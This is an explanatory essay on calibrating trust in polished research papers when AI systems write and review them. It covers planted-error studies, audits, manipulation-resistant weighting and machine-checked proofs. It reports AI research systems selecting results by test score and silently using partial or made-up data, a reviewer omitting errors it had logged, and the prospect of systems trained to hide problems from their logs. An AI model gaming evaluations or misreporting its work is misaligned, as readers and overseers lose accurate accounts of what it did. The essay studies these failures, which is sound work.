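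A model's accuracy can be stable across phrasings and still be poor. The smallest InternVL3 model accepted 84% of the supported claims and 81% of the contradicted ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a claim was supported, however the claim was phrased. The largest Qwen model accepted 78% and 20% respectively, which gives its approval a likelihood ratio of about 4.

These models were given a narrow question and the evidence, which may be why rewriting affected their judgments less than it affected the AI reviewers' scores in Li and colleagues' experiment. Adding an argument seems to affect AI judges more than improving the wording. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges decided whether answers were correct. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, they rejected it about 13 percentage points less often on average,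 and a plain explanation worked as well as one written to persuade. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead became more likely to reject the wrong answers.

### Better reviews and planted errors

The most favourable evidence about AI checking of whole papers comes from King and Worthington. Their human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before submission, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of those reviews as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same anonymized manuscripts under the same guidelines, and GPT-5.5 judged the results. In a further check against the manuscripts, the AI reviews' rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviews' rate. The AI reviews cited no invented sources.

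Earlier comparisons with older models disagreed. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

None of this measures how many flaws a review misses, because the service asked for constructive advice and nobody had a list of the errors in each draft. A reviewer can make ten accurate and useful comments and still overlook the mistake that invalidates the paper. A reviewer can also outperform people who find three errors out of nine and still miss most of the errors.

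Planting errors in papers gives researchers a known list to test reviewers against. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, which is a bad sign for readers who hope AI will notice what an author left out. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging everything.

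*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports an even wider range of detection rates for 177 errors in astrophysics papers. The best system found about 71% of the errors, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41%. Two open models trained specifically to review machine learning papers found at most 2.3%, and they did hardly better on machine learning papers. A reader therefore learns very little from hearing only that an AI reviewed a paper.

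Reviewers do worse when the flaw is in the reasoning or in how the parts of a paper fit together. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) planted flaws in the logic of papers for *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* and found no significant effect on the automatic reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a newer system that caught 27% of the errors in 115 of those papers, more than any rival system. It also recorded some errors in its working log but left them out of the final review. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), 61% of 1,445 AI reviews mentioned a figure that contradicted the text, but only 3.25% identified the contradiction. A review that mentioned the figure but missed the contradiction would have looked attentive to an editor who hadn't compared the figure with the text.

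Overclaiming is also hard to detect. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested 11 models on 200 papers with known issues. On average, the models found 50% of the problems in formal results but only 35% of the places where the prose claimed more than the mathematics supported. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every known issue in 46% of the papers.

Varga (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, reports that six models all recognized that a gesture-recognition study had probably tested its system on the same people it had trained on. But the test used only this one paper, with no sound paper for comparison, and the prompt asked whether the results were free from this kind of leak. The models could therefore have succeeded by being suspicious of any study they were shown.

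### When the flawed version looks more careful

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can judge methodology. They summarized experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers as proposals of about 1,000 words, then made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, typically changing about 2% of the text. Models were shown each pair in both orders and asked to pick the sounder design. They got credit only if they chose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%.

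Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Some of its errors may come from invalid pairs, because human validators estimated that only 86% were valid. Ebadian and colleagues also made the test harder by removing the pairs that their models found easy. But the differences between two nearly identical proposals show a model where to look, and readers of a published paper don't have tampered and untampered versions to compare.

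The models often explained wrong choices by citing features of polish, such as the flawed design looking more specific, more transparent or closer to standard practice. One model chose a design whose image captions leaked information into training, because the proposal disclosed the leak and the sound version left the procedure unspecified. Hopewell and colleagues warn readers of trial reports against the same mistake of treating complete reporting as a safeguard. A failure to check can't explain the mistake here, because the models were asked to judge the method and examined the right passage. They counted the clear description of the flaw in the design's favor.

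### Checking and using by the same model

The results make more sense once we separate two tasks. In one, the model is asked to decide whether a claim is right. In the other, it is asked for something else, such as an estimate or an answer to a question, and checking the claim only helps it produce that. Studies differ in the models and flaws they use, so the best way to test this distinction is to give one model both tasks with the same material.

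Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested models on questions about whether anyone had already studied a research topic. In ordinary answers, the models often said that a cited paper came close to answering the question when it differed in several important ways. Zyskind then had the models check each cited paper separately, using the full text where available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. They were therefore about 14 times as likely to reject a wrong claim as a correct one, far better than the ratio of about 1.7 for writing style in replicated studies. The claims concern what earlier papers cover, not whether those papers are sound, and the wrong and correct claims came from somewhat different questions. Even so, the separate checks showed selective discernment that the models had shown little of in their ordinary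 answers.

The same split appeared in the models' overall verdicts. Zyskind used 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, so earlier work shouldn't have answered them. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgments and what they told the user. The newer models in Yang and Wang's study were better at acting on flaws, so progress on one kind of task doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

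A model can also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played a judge whose counsel had supplied material with a planted error, while the correct record was available. The judges adopted the error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. They explicitly corrected it in 9%, and in 25% when the instructions stated a duty to check. Some models may have remembered the real case. Either way, a person who reads the ruling usually gets a sound decision but doesn't learn that counsel's material was unreliable, and might use it again.

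If the difference between the tasks causes the problem, including the result of the check in the answer should fix it. Zyskind built answers from a fixed template that stated the model's separate judgment first and then used its own checks of the cited papers. With this template, Astra's share of clear answers rose from 8% to 95%, and the share for six systems working from the same papers rose from 52% to 92%. Telling the models to begin with their judgment raised the latter share only to 63%, because they then described the earlier work in a way that made the question sound partly answered.

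A separate check helps only if it finds the flaw. It would have helped with the impossible correlation in Pradhan and Goley's disease scenario, but hardly at all with the impossible p-value, which the models mentioned in 8% of reviews. Ordinary software may be more reliable for flaws that can be stated as a rule. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compares a program that tests research claims against recorded evidence with AI judges given the same evidence. The program caught all 553 planted faults, while the judges caught about 60% and sometimes passed a claim despite a listed counterexample. Giving a judge a calculator didn't improve detection, because the judge rarely used the result.

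## How to set the right amount of deference

Deference is calibrated when readers trust polish as much as its current link with correctness warrants. Warnings alone don't reliably produce this, as Pradhan and Goley found with AI readers. A more dependable procedure has four steps: finding out what pressure the work was under, giving most weight to the features that are hardest to fake, checking a random sample of papers to see how well those features still indicate correctness, and committing in advance to how much they will count. A civil servant with an hour can take the first two steps, but the other two need an institution, such as a journal, a funder or her own department.

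### What the authors had to satisfy

The pressure on a paper depends on who had to approve it, how many attempts the authors had, and whether they could see the reviewer's criteria beforehand. Authors who can run the reviewer themselves can keep trying until the paper passes.

The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer approved 83% of the 2025 papers that a conference had accepted and 52% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 1.6. If authors could run this reviewer privately on three versions of each paper and submit any version that passed, and the three verdicts were independent, 99.5% of the accepted papers and 89% of the rest would have a version that passed. The ratio would fall to 1.1, so readers would learn very little from the reviewer's approval, even though the reviewer was as accurate as before. Verdicts on versions of the same paper will usually be similar, so the real drop should be smaller.

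Some criteria have to be public. Authors can't report how they generated a random sequence if nobody tells them that readers need to know this. But a journal can publish its reporting checklist and still keep secret which figures it will recalculate and which papers it will examine in full.

If the civil servant can't find out how a paper was approved, she has to average over the likely processes. In the earlier example, doing so made polish very weak evidence of good research.

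### Ranking features by the cost of faking them

The features of a paper differ greatly in how much work it takes to fake them:

| Feature | What an author has to do to fake it |
|---|---|
| Clear prose and methodological register | Ask a language model |
| Statistics that agree with one another | Recalculate every figure that the false one affects |
| References that exist and support the claims | Find real papers that say the right things |
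| Code and data that reproduce the results | Invent or alter a dataset so that it gives the result and still looks real |
| Success on tests the author couldn't see | Get lucky, or get hold of the test |

The order can change. For example, someone who has simulated a whole dataset can calculate every statistic from it, and the figures will agree without further effort. Features also have to be easy for honest authors to produce. Real references are easy to provide because an honest author has presumably already read the papers.

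A feature near the top of the table can still be worth checking, because failing an easy test is a bad sign even when passing it means little. One such test is whether a paper's references exist, which reviewers for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, evidently didn't check. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company GPTZero examined 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and found at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, although at least three reviewers had assessed each paper. One paper cited "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another contained 15 invented references. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from the publicity, but anyone can confirm that a cited paper doesn't exist.

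Reviewers who only sample the references will often miss the invented ones. The affected papers had about two invented references on average. If a paper has 50 references and two are invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 19% chance of finding at least one, while software can look up all 50.

An invented reference suggests that nobody read the final text closely, but it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong. Real references are even weaker evidence that the results are right. If 40% of the papers were unsound and all 51 with invented references were among them, removing those 51 would raise the share of sound papers only from 60% to 60.6%.

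The tests at the bottom of the table include a replication by another team with new data, or a prediction the author made before anyone knew the outcome. In machine learning, the usual version is a test set, which is data kept aside until the system is finished. A test set works only if nobody uses the results to decide what to report.

### What workflow artifacts reveal

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested whether two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, followed that rule. Luo and colleagues invented a problem for the systems so that the answer couldn't have been in their training data. The task was to classify sequences of coloured symbols by a hidden rule, such as that a sequence must contain exactly three triangles and have red as its fourth colour.

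Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist both choose which experiment to report by having a language model score the candidates. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidates, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, and then reversed the order of the test results. Agent Laboratory picked the top-ranked candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. After the reversal, the AI Scientist picked the worst candidate in almost half of its trials. The systems were therefore choosing partly by test score, which means the reported score overstates how good the method is.

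Other problems were harder to attribute to a motive. Agent Laboratory mostly evaluated its methods on whichever four datasets came first in the list. The AI Scientist favoured easier datasets when it could see the best previous score on each. Both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up data, without mentioning it in the paper.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect such problems. They assembled an equal number of flawed and clean cases, covering five kinds of flaw, and had the model judge them either from the manuscript alone or with workflow artifacts, meaning the logs and code behind the paper. They reported accuracy and an F1 score, which combines how many flaws the model caught with how many of its warnings were right. The last four rows are rough estimates from those two scores:

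| | Manuscript alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.7% | 81.5% |
| F1 score | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Flawed cases flagged | 34% | 79% |
| Clean cases flagged | 26% | 16% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.3 | 5 |
| Chance that a flagged paper is flawed, if 10% of papers are | 12% | 36% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the manuscripts were almost no help in detecting flaws. That is unsurprising for a flaw like selective reporting, since the evidence is in the experiments the paper leaves out. In an earlier version of the study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), logs greatly improved detection of biased choices of dataset, metric and result. Adding code helped especially when the system had implemented something incorrectly.

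Even an auditor with the artifacts makes mistakes. If a tenth of papers were flawed, nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms. The test may also have been easier than real auditing. Luo and colleagues gave the model detection rules written for these particular flaws, and they planted some of the flaws because the systems rarely or never produced them. They warn that the method may miss new or adversarial problems, especially ones that leave no trace in the logs.

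### Auditing a random sample

Even a good ranking of features goes out of date as authors get new tools. An institution can find out how well polish still indicates good research by thoroughly checking a random sample of papers. The sample has to be random because an editor who checks only suspicious-looking papers will never learn how many of the others are flawed. Liu and colleagues propose that conferences have AI agents examine every paper, while human volunteers settle disputes and inspect a random sample of the cases that seemed uncontroversial.

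Suppose a department checks 50 polished papers and ten fail. The best estimate is that 20% of polished papers are unsound, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. The sample is large enough to show that more than a few percent of polished papers are unsound, but too small to tell whether the rate is one in eight or one in three.

The department also needs to check unpolished papers, or it won't know whether polished ones are any more likely to be sound. If 20 out of 50 unpolished papers fail, 60% of them are sound, compared with 80% of polished papers. If 80% of all papers are polished, polish then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. With samples this small, though, the real gap in soundness could be anywhere from about 2 to 37 percentage points.

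If an audit of 50 polished papers finds no unsound ones, it rules out only failure rates above roughly 6%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. If 1% of papers contain a concealed flaw, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 50 will include none of them. The department would have to check about 300 papers for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, and its checkers would then have to recognize the flaw.

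Audits can also deter authors from hiding flaws, but only if the penalty is large enough to make up for the low chance of being audited. Suppose a publication is again worth 300 hours of work and a convincing fake takes 40, for a net gain of 260 hours. If an institution audits 5% of papers and always finds the flaw, exposure must set the author back more than 5,200 hours, or about two and a half years of work, to deter the fake.

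### Committing to a lower weight

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that an institution that knows how informative a feature is can do better by giving it less weight than that informativeness suggests, because authors respond to the weight.

In their model, each author has a quality η, which the reader wants to estimate, and a gaming ability γ, which covers both the skill and the willingness to manipulate. The reader sees only a score x and estimates quality as βx plus a constant, so β is the weight she gives the score. Authors respond by raising their scores:

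x = η + mβγ

The constant m reflects how easy the score is to manipulate. If all authors were equally able to manipulate it, the reader could subtract the same amount from every score and recover the quality exactly. Because authors differ in this ability, a high score could come from good research or from a lot of manipulation.

Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which m is 1, and quality and gaming ability are independent and vary equally. With the best choice of constant, the reader's average squared error is then

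(1 − β)² + β⁴

| How the reader sets the weight | Weight β | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Keeps updating the weight to fit the latest data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Trusts the score as if nobody manipulated it | 1 | 1.00 |

Here, trusting the score completely is as bad as ignoring it. A reader who starts with complete trust will notice her mistakes and lower the weight she gives the score. Authors will then manipulate less, and she can settle at a weight of 0.68, which matches what the data show. Lowering the weight further to 0.59 makes the scores more informative, which reduces the error from manipulation from 0.32 to 0.26, while underusing the scores adds back only 0.03.

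The commitment is necessary because a weight of 0.59 leads authors to manipulate less, and an analyst who looked at the new data would then recommend 0.74. If the institution followed that advice, authors would go back to manipulating. A journal therefore has to announce its policy and keep to it even when its own data seem to show that the weight is too low.

The civil servant can't gain anything this way by herself, because no author adjusts a paper to suit one reader. She should therefore use whatever weight fits the papers in front of her. Frankel and Kartik expect the same of individual colleges that use admission tests. But a large journal or a group of funders has enough influence to change what authors do.

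Frankel and Kartik's results suggest reducing the weight most for the features that are easiest to manipulate, which again means discounting prose more than data. But the advice can reverse when the behaviour that raises the score is useful in itself. If a journal rewards authors for sharing data, some will share it only for the reward, but readers will still be able to check their work. The journal may therefore want to give data sharing more weight than its value as evidence justifies.

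### Why partial reform can fail

An institution that changes its policy still depends on what everyone else does. Liu and colleagues model this as a game between authors and reviewers. Authors either aim for acceptance or do exploratory work whose reception is less certain. Reviewers either assess papers carefully or rely on proxies such as presentation. Over time, people in each group switch to whichever strategy works better for them.

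In the paper's main example, acceptance is worth 1 to an author, exploratory research costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented research costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while proxy reviewers do the reverse. An author's average payoff is therefore:

| | All reviewers careful | All reviewers use proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.35 | 0.55 |
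| Exploratory work | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews use proxies for quality. Authors who aim for acceptance add to reviewers' workload, and once they are more than half of all authors, careful reviewing is no longer worth the effort.

The game has two stable outcomes. In one, reviewers check papers carefully and authors do exploratory work. In the other, reviewers rely on proxies and authors write to satisfy those proxies. In the second outcome, an author who switches to exploratory work loses 0.30, and a reviewer who starts checking carefully spends extra time for too little reward. Neither gains by changing first, even if both would prefer the first outcome.

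Suppose a conference stuck in the second outcome pays for careful reviews of half its papers. Acceptance-oriented work then earns an author 0.45 on average and exploratory work 0.35, so authors keep doing acceptance-oriented work. The payoffs are equal when the conference pays for careful reviews of 75% of its papers, and a recovery from any mixed starting point is guaranteed only above that level. A smaller programme could look like a failure even though a larger one would have worked, but it might succeed in a community that was already close to switching.

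Support for careful reviewing can be temporary. In one simulation, 80% of authors were aiming for acceptance and 80% of reviews used proxies. Rewarding careful reviewing for at least 43 units of the model's time permanently restored the better outcome. If the reward ended sooner, the old habits returned.

Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, so the 75% isn't an estimate for any real conference. The ranking of the two outcomes is also an assumption. Both have a 65% acceptance rate, and the proxy outcome is worse only because they value an acceptance-oriented paper at 0.6 and an exploratory one at 1. If they valued an acceptance-oriented paper at 1.2, the proxy outcome would be better. Counting publications can't distinguish the two outcomes, and that seems to hold more generally.

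Faster paper production could remove the good outcome altogether. If authors can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time that one exploratory paper takes, the acceptance-oriented strategy earns 0.70 and the exploratory one 0.45, so authors would switch to acceptance-oriented papers even when every reviewer is careful.

### Judging the plan before the results

Registered Reports are a reform that changes what reviewers can reward. A journal reviews the research question and planned methods before anyone knows the results. If it approves the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013.

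In a Registered Report, reviewers evaluate the study's plan, whereas ordinary preregistration only puts a plan on file, and reviewers may never open it. Because the decision comes before any analysis, an author can't win approval by running a hundred analyses and submitting the most impressive. Authors also have less reason to exaggerate their findings afterwards or hide a disappointing one.

Polish still matters under this format, since reviewers could favour a well-written plan over a better one. Somebody also has to check that the authors followed the approved plan. An author could still invent the data, although guaranteed publication removes one motive for doing so. Liu and colleagues suggest having AI agents compare the plan with the artifacts and the final claims, while people judge whether any changes were justified. They note that theory and open-ended exploration need a different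 arrangement, since such work has no fixed hypothesis to approve in advance.

### When a computer checks every step

At the far end of the scale, a reader doesn't need any polish. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. According to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, an early draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge didn't want to publish a "massive unreadable travesty of slop".

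The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's verdict depends on a small program called the kernel, which tests each step against basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

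Nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or the quality of anyone's writing. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human yet understood the proof. That doesn't matter for deciding whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to learn from the proof's ideas will still need someone to explain them clearly.

As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, the Lean kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the conjecture in the title. The Lean community certified the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as well as the proof.

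Most empirical research can't be settled this way, because its correctness depends on events outside the file. A computer can confirm that a dataset and a program produce a published figure, but it can't tell from them whether a doctor really assigned patients at random or whether the respondents to a survey exist. The translation problem is also harder, because "the training improved morale" could correspond to many different measurements, whereas mathematicians can agree on an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Machine checks such as those Kostakos wants for his appendices can therefore cover the analysis, but somebody still has to find out where the data came from.

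### What checking costs, and who pays

The most obvious drawback of auditing is the time it takes. If a thorough check takes a month, one person needs more than four years to audit 50 papers. AI agents can shorten this, but only for computational work. Audits therefore make more sense as a shared service, whose results every reader can use, than as a task for each department. Storage costs also rise when an AI system keeps a record of every step. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary systems make disclosure harder.

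Strict requirements also favour authors with money and staff. A large laboratory may have someone whose job is to prepare data for release, while a doctor at a small hospital would have to do it at weekends. In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming ability can include an author's resources, so a feature that better-off authors can produce more easily may partly measure wealth.

Some honest authors can't share their data because it would identify patients. A reader who insisted on data would have discarded about three-quarters of the papers that SCORE examined. When a paper's data are unavailable, a reader's confidence in it should usually stay near the base rate for similar papers, whereas data that contradict the results should count heavily against it. Dishonest authors can also claim confidentiality to hide invented data. An independent auditor who can inspect confidential records on the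 reader's behalf would help to tell honest authors from dishonest ones, and an institution could pay for the audit so that poorer authors don't have to.

Finally, once artifacts affect decisions, people have a reason to game them. *Data-NoMAD* (2025), which presents a tool for protecting the integrity of survey data, lists ways to doctor a dataset, including editing entries, deleting inconvenient rows and adding fictional respondents. In its example, an experiment tests whether negative advertising discourages voting by showing 52 people a political advertisement and 48 people one for clothing. If half of each group intend to vote, the advertisement has had no effect. Changing 12 answers from yes to no in the first group lowers its rate from 50% to 27%, which makes the difference between the groups statistically significant. The file still has 100 respondents, and anybody who reruns the code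 will reproduce the false result.

The same pressure that reduced mentions of shortcuts in the output of Google's model could affect the logs of AI systems. If journals reject papers because of problems recorded in the logs, developers will have a reason to train systems to leave such problems out. Records that the computing platform makes automatically, such as which files a program opened and when, should be harder to tidy up than an agent's own account of its work. But these records are only as trustworthy as whoever runs the platform, and a company testing its own product may be both the platform's operator and the paper's author.
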